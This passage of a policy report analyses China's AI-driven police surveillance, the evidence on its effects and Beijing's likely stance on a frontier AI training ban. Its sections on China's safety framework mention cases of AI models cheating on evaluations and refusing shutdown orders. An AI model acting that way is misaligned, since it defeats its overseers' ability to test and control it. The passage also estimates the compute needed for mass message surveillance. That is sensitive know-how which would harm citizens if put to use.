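The estimate's margin of error is wide, running from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. It covers only unrest that varies with the weather, and it counts contracts, which may not have led to working equipment. Some contracts may also have had little to do with protest, since the buyers include urban management offices. Beraja and colleagues say they do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability.

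The companies gained too. In the two years after a first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company released about 10 more software products, including commercial ones, a rise of 49 percent. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues see a cycle in which repression funds innovation that improves repression, though they describe the new products as mostly small inventions. Much of this cycle would continue under a ban, since most camera products need little training.

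### Police records, arrests and public spending

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that people in a dictatorship hide their opinions from a government that might punish them, so officials cannot tell determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. The cheapest way to prevent an uprising is then to spend on things that everyone values, so that the dissatisfied stay at home. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper. Xu therefore predicted that better surveillance would lead to more arrests and less generous public spending.

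To test this, Xu used the uneven progress of the Golden Shield project, which connected police databases. About 40 prefectures finished the first phase by 2005 and some 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending on police, prosecutors and courts changed in the two groups, assuming that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. Counties in the early prefectures spent 11.6 percent more. A version that accounted for the previous year's spending gave 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two figures as the upper and lower bounds.

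A later phase put camera systems into 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared them with other counties using a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, which gave 4,531 usable cases from 2006 to 2017. Each pilot county detained about 0.1 more activists a year, against an average of 0.13 per county, so the number almost doubled. Across the 660 counties, that is only about 60 more recorded detentions a year, though the list must miss many.

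Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly in counties with the new databases. Counties in the camera pilot had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, but the pilot had no clear effect on school enrolment or welfare centres. By 2017 the gap in detentions had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but had no data to decide between the two explanations.

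Police budgets also pay for ordinary crime-fighting, so the spending figures are a rough measure of repression. More importantly, the study is a limited guide to the effects of a ban because Xu examined population databases, identity-card scanners and cameras, which need little or no AI and which the draft agreement would not restrict.

In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that during the camera boom of 2014 to 2019, crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime in public view. To test whether the cameras caused the difference, they used the fact that cities with camera manufacturers already nearby tended to install more of them. Residents of heavily monitored cities also felt safer and were more satisfied with the government. Xu's earlier finding and this one can both be true, since most people never meet the police as political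 suspects.

Digital surveillance may also cause less resentment than informants do. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu 2020) describes a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but the digital kind did less damage to people's trust in one another and in the regime. Students are an unusual group, though Xu found a similar pattern in a national survey.

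Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, found that people complied more with the authorities when surveillance was new, then less as they got used to it and reassessed the risk. They drew on their own fieldwork and on two pilot surveillance projects that happened to coincide with national social surveys. If this pattern holds generally, the state needs regular upgrades to maintain the same level of compliance, and a freeze would prevent some of those upgrades.

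None of these studies measures language models. The police began installing them in large numbers only in 2025, and the data on protests, arrests and crime end by 2020.

### Pei's case for people over machines

Minxin Pei, who studied the party's local political-legal committees, argues in his book *The Sentinel State* that technology is the less important part of Chinese surveillance. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he calls labour and organisation the backbone of the system. China has about 2 million uniformed police. It would have about 8.5 million secret police if it had as many per head as East Germany did, but The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts the Ministry of Public Security's domestic security agency at roughly 100,000.

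The party makes up the difference with informants. Pei estimates from local yearbooks that 9.8 to 15.4 million people report to the authorities, mostly without pay. Only about 3 percent of what they report concerns known enemies of the party, such as dissidents. Officials use the rest to learn what is going on in society and where trouble might start. Two official watch programmes cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people. Local governments may assign five people to watch one target around sensitive dates. Doing that for everyone in the programmes would take 36 to 64 million watchers, so the state can do it for only a few.

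Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that surveillance technology is easy to defeat, since a mask or a hat makes a face hard to recognise and aluminium foil stops a phone from giving away its location. Informants are much harder to guard against, because nobody knows which colleague is one. The state's slow decisions are another weakness. The 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns caught Beijing by surprise on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and Shanghai lost time waiting for instructions, a delay that better cameras would not have prevented. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), adds that the movement had grown for months despite heavy censorship.

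Pei may underestimate the surveillance technology because the yearbooks he uses cover staff and informants in some detail but contain little about software. He admits that outsiders know very little about how the system's technology works. He also accepts that technology makes the Chinese system more powerful than East Germany's, because the police in Shanghai can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as she switches on her phone.

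His account fits the statistical studies better than it first appears, because a technology that prevents perhaps a quarter of one kind of unrest can be useful without being central. AI seems to replace some labour. Beraja and colleagues found that police hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. But Xu found that the earlier databases raised security spending, probably because officers had more people to follow up.

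Pei's account of how the system could fail is the part of his argument most useful for judging future AI. He thinks the system works while about 1 percent of the population needs watching, but might be overwhelmed if a long economic slump raised that to 2 percent. Local governments, which pay about 85 percent of the cost of domestic security, would be short of money at the same time.

### What more capable models could change

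A language model can relieve part of the shortage of staff that Pei describes. Suppose the watch lists grew to 28 million people, or 2 percent of the population, and DeepSeek-R1 read 10,000 tokens of messages, travel records and reports about each of them every day. At two operations per active parameter per token, that takes

2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations a day

or about 240 H100s at full use. With the fivefold allowance for idle time used for censorship, the police would need about 1,200 H100s, which equals four of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems. The state could afford this today. It would still need people to knock on doors, and those are the people Pei expects it to run out of.

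Reading everybody's messages would take more computing power, but not an impossible amount. If a billion people each wrote 1,000 tokens a day and R1 read each person's conversations once each evening, the police would need about 4,300 H100s on the same assumptions. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 820. Both estimates assume that the messaging companies hand over the text.

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) observes that widely available language models can already sort texts, pick out names, judge the mood of a message and map who knows whom, all jobs that state surveillance systems depend on. They can also write software, which may matter just as much in a country where police databases are still hard to join. Chinese open-weight models can do all of these jobs to some degree, and the chatbot study by Liu and colleagues suggests that Chinese models can also make political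 distinctions.

A stronger model would make fewer mistakes. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each day, a billion people would produce a million false alerts, and at five minutes each they would occupy about 10,400 officers. That is about half a percent of the uniformed police, a heavy but bearable burden. If it wrongly flagged only one person in 100,000, about 100 officers would be enough. A stronger model might also connect a remark with something the same person wrote months earlier, or catch a new code word without being told. But it could not detect views that people no longer put in writing, and Xu warns that repression may teach citizens to hide their views even better, which would leave the software less text to analyze.

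Agents that investigate by themselves depend much more on future progress. Weber imagines an agent that cancels the holiday booking of someone the police have confined to one area. Another might replace the "invitation to tea", a polite name for police questioning, with a phone interview and listen for signs of repentance. Officers would have to approve each action, but Weber expects most of them to click "confirm" without much thought.

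Such work has many steps, and mistakes add up. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, with nobody correcting it, finishes a 20-step investigation without an error only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 percent per step the figure is 82 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 98 percent. An improvement that would be barely noticeable in sorting messages can therefore determine whether an agent is usable. Police could help weaker models by adding checks between the steps, but each check by a person reduces the labour saved.

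Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI can reduce the party's reliance on police officers, and thinks this change has begun. The essay's Portuguese edition, *O estado de vigilância impulsionado por IA da China* (2026), describes language models taking over the work of officers who direct patrols from command centres. Cheung and Lau found mostly pilot projects at about the same time, so Weber may be describing the most advanced cities.

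Chinese police have plans that go beyond their current practice. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026) reports that police in the south-eastern coastal province of Fujian patented a system that combines sound sensors, cameras and official reports to spot possible "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots. The patent shows what the police want to build, but it is not evidence that the system works.

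The third change would be political, as the party would need fewer people to carry out a crackdown. Today a crackdown needs the cooperation of many, any of whom can be slow, warn a target or refuse. Xu points out that a large force of human agents can itself threaten a dictator. Surveillance that needs fewer of them lowers that risk, and if it stops protests early, the ruler also depends less on soldiers to suppress them. Today's models can take over some reading, sorting and drafting, but they cannot detain anybody or persuade a frightened neighbour to talk. Replacing the people who make arrests and question neighbours would probably matter more than any gain in accuracy to a party that fears disloyalty in its own ranks, but it would take much more capable AI agents and, for arrests, capable robots.

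The party might hesitate to use such systems even if it could have them. Weber asks what happens when officials no longer understand the systems they govern with. A faulty model would repeat the same mistake in every county that uses it, whereas a lazy censor's mistakes are limited to one office. Weber also expects people to keep finding ways around the system, especially when officials' mistakes cause hardship.

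### How far Chinese models trail the frontier

Scher and colleagues based their estimate of a six-month Chinese lag on a 2025 benchmark index, so the estimate may be out of date. Benchmarks are also a weak guide to how well models would handle a long investigation in Chinese, so the gap in police work could be larger or smaller.

Ordinary police stations lag further behind the frontier. A county bureau that installed R1 in February 2025 and never replaced it was using a model about 20 months old by October 2026, although DeepSeek had released newer ones. This delay probably matters little for summarising case files, but more for agents.

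A freeze would hold the gap between American and Chinese models roughly where it was. American companies would keep the models they had already trained, and Chinese developers could not legally train a rival above the cap. They might still close part of the gap by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Weber describes Stanford researchers who built a capable system this way for under $50, using answers from a Google model. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, $50 buys 25 hours, or about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The training limits would not stop a Chinese company from doing the same, though the restrictions on research might. The company would also need access to the stronger model's answers.

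The police would also gain from applying existing models to more of their work, which takes time and money but no frontier training. Much of what language models could add to surveillance is still to come, even if models get no better than those of 2026.

### Whether a ban would entrench the party

A critic could therefore argue that a ban would lock in the Chinese state's advantage over its people. The police would keep their current tools, with no new limits on how they used them, and Beijing would have a veto over the agreement's decisions. Citizens would lose, perhaps for decades, whatever future AI might have offered them, such as foreign chatbots too useful for the state to block.

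ASPI, the Australian institute that published the study by Ryan and colleagues, supports part of this complaint. In *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, it argues that Silicon Valley's idea of AI safety leaves out abuse by governments. The draft agreement also leaves this out.

Scher and colleagues grant that centralised AI infrastructure and monitored training could serve authoritarian ends. But they think the present course is far worse, because the first to build a superintelligence that obeyed them could gain unmatched economic, military or technological power. They expect a private company to build it with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control and no obvious way to remove them. A halt would give governments time to build institutions that could prevent this. Where the agreement expanded a government's powers at home, they suggest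 limits such as narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries.

This reply has weak points. It concerns an obedient superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues also believe that developers are not on track to build one that obeys anybody. On their own view, a race is therefore more likely to end in loss of human control than in the dictator they describe. The reply also offers little to readers who doubt that superintelligence is near. The safeguards that Scher and colleagues propose depend on courts, journalists and legislatures that can hold a government to its promises. China lacks these, and control by several countries would face Beijing's veto.

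The Chinese police will have today's tools with or without a ban. Without one, they will also get stronger models, perhaps six months after American companies build them. The objection therefore holds only if further progress would help Chinese citizens more than it helped the police.

Most of the evidence suggests the opposite. Dragu and Lupu (2023), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, analysed this contest with game theory, the mathematics of how opponents respond to each other. In their model, new technology helps both the people who organise against a government and the government that tries to stop them in advance, and the government may gain the advantage. Such a model shows only what could follow from its assumptions. But Xu notes that two decades of the internet, which many people expected to spread democracy, brought no widespread collapse of dictatorships,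 and the Chinese data show surveillance leading to more arrests. However, the protests of 2022 show that people can still organise under heavy surveillance, but they do not show that organising would be easier if both sides had better AI.

A freeze would also give citizens time to adapt. If compliance fades as people grow used to a system, as Chen and Zhan found, police who stopped getting better tools would lose some control. But the police would still get narrow upgrades, so citizens would gain little.

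The veto seems to matter less than the critic fears. It covers decisions made under the agreement, and none of those concerns how a government treats its residents. It would matter if other governments later tried to add limits on surveillance, but Beijing could refuse them without a veto, as it does now.

The agreement would do more to strengthen the state's hold over computing inside China. Once officials had moved the smaller clusters into shared facilities, universities and private companies would depend on sites the authorities supervised. This might change little for Chinese technology companies, which already answer closely to the state, but an independent laboratory would lose a freedom it still has.

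The tools could also spread abroad. Beraja and colleagues counted 176 export deals by Chinese face recognition companies, and the draft agreement would not stop more. Pei doubts that buyers could reproduce China's level of control, because they cannot import the party's informants and local committees. ASPI wants democracies to restrict exports of surveillance technology, which they could do alongside a ban. Those restrictions would not cover sales by Chinese companies, however, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept limits on such sales in the same agreement.

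## How much the fear of losing these systems would weigh in Beijing

A freeze would leave Chinese police, censors and courts with nearly all the AI they use now. Beijing would still decide based on how it saw the loss, and the evidence of its view is indirect. That evidence comes from official plans for governing AI, the Foreign Ministry's answers to American calls for a slowdown, and the 2026 talks between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

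### Official plans for governing AI

China's international proposals treat AI as something every country should develop. The Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls on governments to assess risks, test models and share information about threats. It also encourages public bodies to lead in using AI in services such as health care, education and transport.

At the United Nations two months later, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that global governance should protect the right of all countries to develop AI. The ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) reports that he also called for equal participation and decision-making. The draft agreement fits these positions badly, because it would limit development everywhere and at first leave decisions to a council of two. Beijing might welcome its seat, but it would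 have to explain to other developing countries why it had accepted a privilege it had argued against.

Xi himself opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. His speech was about building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that he called for a "symphony of global cooperation".

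China's domestic guidance discusses danger in more detail. On 14 September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration guided the committee's work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is guidance, but Chinese standards and industry rules build on it.

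OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary on a South Korean news site, compares the framework with the debate in the US Congress, where proposals include audits, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. The Chinese list covers the same catastrophic risks and adds others, such as content that threatens the state's ideological security. It discusses real cases of models that cheated on evaluations or refused orders to shut down. It recommends giving each AI agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and revoking the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service.

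These are rules for building and using AI, and they assume that companies will keep improving it. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from the state radio network CNR, describes three layers of testing in which companies assess their own models, outside testers verify the results and regulators run spot checks. In the same report, an official from the Cyberspace Administration's data centre admits that China still lacks regular professional testing for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. Neither summary mentions a cap on training.

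OhmyNews points out that the framework lists supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI. American officials defend those controls as a safety measure, so the two governments would start any negotiation disagreeing about whether restricting chips reduces risk or creates it.

### The answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

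The Foreign Ministry answered twice, and Guancha's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) reproduces both exchanges in Chinese from the ministry's website. On 14 September a Reuters journalist asked about the slowdown and Amodei's remarks on China. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that spreading "threat narratives" and pursuing confrontation served nobody's interests, but he didn't comment on the slowdown.

The next day, Bloomberg asked the ministry to elaborate and to say how it assessed the risk that AI could help someone make biological weapons. Guo gave a fuller answer this time. He said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) translates this as preventing AI from "getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find an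 effective solution and that the UN should be the main channel. He said nothing specific about biological weapons, and he neither supported nor rejected a slowdown.

The first answer attracted more dramatic headlines, but the second is a better guide to policy. It accepts part of the warning while rejecting American companies' right to set the terms. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) cites an Anthropic scientist, one of the researchers who prompted the debate, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Guo did not endorse anything like that, and a spokesman's concern about control commits his government to very little.

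State media were harsher, with the Global Times calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, objects more calmly in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. He accepts that some of Amodei's proposals have legitimate security grounds, but says they become competition policy if they are judged by whether they delay China. He thinks the United States and China disagree about who defines the rules, and should start with limited risks that both want to avoid and can verify.

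### Which AI the party fears

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, heads China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2026 he published a list of six risks from AI in a magazine on internet policy. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises them in his order:

- Hostile forces could mass-produce political rumours and fake videos at low cost, threatening political and ideological security.
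- Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos make cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic.
- Chinese users leak sensitive data when they use foreign AI products.
- Countries that dominate the technology could restrict others' access to it.
- AI develops faster than laws and institutions can adapt, which strains social governance.
- AI is changing how armies fight.

Chen puts political security first, as one would expect from a security minister, but he describes AI mainly as a weapon for the party's enemies and a source of disorder. His list does not include losing the state's own surveillance tools. The closest item is the fourth, on foreign restrictions, which HK01's summary presents as a problem for industry and innovation.

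The party therefore seems to fear AI outside its own control, such as a foreign chatbot that discusses Tiananmen or a cheap program that writes rumours. It also seems to fear AI that no human can control, which is the concern behind MIRI's proposal. Chinese officials tend to merge the two fears when they promise AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", since a model could fail that test by refusing to shut down or by criticising Xi.

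A frontier AI ban would do much more to prevent AI that no human can control than to stop political rumours, which existing models can already write. The Communist Party would have the same reason to sign as everyone else if it took loss of control seriously, but it could get more from its own censors if it worried mainly about rumours.

It is hard to tell how seriously Chinese leaders take the risk of losing control of AI. The framework cites cases of models that refused to shut down, so the officials and experts who advise on regulation know about the problem. Chen's article proposes stronger party leadership, a supervision platform and better risk monitoring, all of which suit a government that expects to manage AI as it grows.

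### The talks with Washington

Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The centre had already held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019.

After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The dialogue's name is misleading, because Trump's officials use "superintelligence" for AI in general, while the draft agreement reserves it for a system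 capable of destroying humanity. China's Foreign Ministry said that it respected the American term and would look for common ground (China Radio International's Korean service, 2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

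Relations were tense in the days before the next meeting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. At that day's Foreign Ministry briefing, a reporter asked about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed blocs, as Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports.

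Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included this agreement. In Xinhua's broader and vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". The news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions "minimum guardrails" without listing any, and says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

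None of these accounts describes a limit on training, chips or model capability. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the competition between the two countries and that American companies had to keep their lead. VOA reports that Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. By late November 2026, Washington had not proposed a ban to Beijing. The two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

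### Looking for signs of the fear

If Chinese leaders feared losing their surveillance and censorship systems, they would probably show it in negotiations by objecting to foreign inspectors, asking for a public security exemption, or bringing internal-security officials into the talks.

Neither Guo's two answers nor the reports of the Washington and Shenzhen meetings contain an objection to inspectors, but those reports don't mention any proposal for inspections. China's wider record is mixed. Its officials stress sovereignty, and OhmyNews reports that the framework's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty. But Beijing does admit inspectors when that suits it. In September 2026 the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and diplomats from 12 countries visited disposal sites in the north-eastern province of Jilin, according to *Foreign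 Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (2026). Japan's army had abandoned the weapons there, so the inspection drew attention to Japan's conduct, whereas inspectors in a police data centre would draw attention to China's.

The same statements and reports contain no request for a public-security exemption. Beijing may not think it needs one, since the draft agreement does not restrict how police use AI. China's Interim Measures for generative AI also exclude systems that organisations do not offer to the public, which covers most police models. Even an explicit request would be weak evidence that Beijing fears losing these systems, because governments with far less surveillance ask for the same thing. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

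Little is public about who negotiates for China. The Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, presented the Shanghai conference to the press (*Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The reports of the two autumn meetings do not list the Chinese officials behind the dialogue, so it is unclear whether police or intelligence officers take part. Chen's article and the Cyberspace Administration's role in the framework show that security agencies do have a say in AI policy at home.

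Silence of this kind is weak evidence, and a rough calculation shows how weak. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent belief that fear of losing domestic control strongly shapes Beijing's position. Suppose also that Beijing would have shown a clear sign by now with a probability of 20 percent if the belief is true and 5 percent if it is false. Seeing no sign then gives

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

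so the analyst's belief falls only from 30 to 27 percent. If the two governments had spent a year bargaining over a text with inspections in it, the probabilities might be 80 and 30 percent. The same silence would then cut the belief to about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but the general point doesn't depend on them, because negotiators seldom fight over clauses that nobody has put in front of them.

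Chinese diplomats would also have a reason to stay quiet even if they were worried. A public demand to protect police systems would confirm what human-rights groups say about those systems. They could instead request lighter inspections, which could pass as ordinary concern for state secrets.

The available evidence shows a different concern about domestic control from the fear of losing these systems. Chen and the framework's drafters worry about what other people could do with AI inside China. That worry supports tighter rules for companies and foreign products, and it could even support a limit on foreign models.

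### Reasons to sign

Beijing's most obvious reason to sign is that its rivals would have to stop too. This matters most if Chinese leaders expect to fall behind. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Amodei thinks strict enforcement of chip controls and related measures could widen the American lead considerably within three to five years. Bessent says China is probably "many years behind" in chips. Both have an interest in saying so, since Amodei wants the controls to continue and Bessent is defending them. If Xi believed them, an early freeze would look better than a race China was likely to lose, because it would hold the gap at its present size.

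A Chinese leader who expected China to catch up would see the ban as an American attempt to stop the race while ahead. ABC News notes that by some measures Chinese models are already as capable as American ones, and usually cheaper. Chinese optimists could add that their companies have managed this despite years of chip controls. The ban could therefore look generous or hostile depending on whether China was expected to catch up, and Chinese officials have probably not agreed on that.

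Beijing might also sign because it shared the fear of losing control of AI. A system that could outplan its operators would threaten a ruling party at least as much as a company. The party has spent decades preventing any organisation in China from becoming powerful enough to act independently of it, and such a system could act independently without having a leader to arrest or a bank account to freeze. However, no Chinese official quoted in these sources makes this argument about the party's interests.

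Beijing would lose little at home, because it would keep its present systems and the censors might even gain. It would also gain a veto over the agreement's decisions, a status it has at the UN Security Council but nowhere in technology.

Chinese leaders could hope for an even better outcome, an American slowdown that China didn't join. Guancha quotes Trump's claim that only China is pleased with the campaign against AI. A government with that hope has little reason to propose a ban itself, and would wait to see whether American politics produced a pause without any Chinese concessions.

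### Reasons to refuse

Distrust of Washington is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and American officials accused the company of training it on the answers of leading US systems and threatened investigations and sanctions. The Ministry of Commerce replied that this technique, called distillation, was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", which the ministry also denied (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

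These disputes would cause distrust between the two governments under any agreement. A Chinese official who thought the distillation charges were a pretext would expect American complaints about a hidden training run to be one too. Under the draft agreement, such a complaint could lead to sanctions or even an attack on the chips. American officials would also doubt Chinese denials.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, asks in the ABC News report what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denied China computing power. A ban would answer part of her question, since the cap on training would also bind American companies. But it would not help China build better chips, because the draft restricts that research too. Beijing could see the ban as a permanent version of the American export controls, to which China itself had agreed.

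Inspections would be a second source of resistance, because the security agencies would object to inspectors whatever they thought of the training cap. The Foreign Ministry could present a refusal to admit them as a defence of sovereignty without mentioning the police.

Losing future upgrades would probably weigh least of these. Chinese police have barely begun to use the kinds of AI that a freeze would hold back, and officials rarely fight hard for equipment they have never had. That could change quickly if the party came to rely on AI agents to replace officers it could no longer afford. A freeze would then threaten its plans for keeping order, and the Ministry of Public Security would have more to fear than inspections.

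### Where domestic control ranks

Chinese leaders do not publish a ranking of their motives, so any ranking is an inference. How much a motive counts against a ban depends on how much the leadership cares about the goal and how much of it a ban would take away. Political security would come first if only the leadership's concern mattered. But a ban would take little of that security away, so it should count for less than its place in party doctrine suggests.

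Economic growth probably matters most to Beijing. Chinese statements on AI repeatedly stress development, including Ma's defence of every country's right to it and Guo's claim to give development and security equal emphasis. In August 2026 a speech by the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, published by Fudan University (2026), listed AI's effects on economic development, social progress and national security, in that order. The order of a diplomatic list is thin evidence. A stronger reason is that a freeze would slow China's growth even if every other country observed it, so China might stay level with its rivals, or ahead of them, and still be poorer than it would have been.

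Military power ranks next among Beijing's concerns, and could rank first. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, described the use of AI by armed forces as an irreversible trend in a June 2026 speech that Fudan University also published. Military strength is relative, so much of the loss would cancel out if the United States also stopped and Beijing believed that it had. A general who expected the United States to cheat would see the ban as a serious military threat, and economic arguments would not reassure him.

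The wish to keep improving surveillance and censorship ranks third, well behind the other two. Party leaders who were willing to accept slower growth and a military freeze would be unlikely to walk away from a ban to get better software for finding people on camera. Fear of inspectors should rank above the loss of upgrades, because it concerns existing systems and secrets the agencies already hold. The army also wants to keep foreigners out, so an observer could not easily tell which ministry had caused a Chinese objection.

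The security agencies would therefore probably have more influence over the terms than over the decision to sign. They could press for automatic checks instead of resident inspectors and for weaker whistleblower protection. An American negotiator would find it harder to concede the second, since informants may be the best chance of discovering an undeclared data centre.
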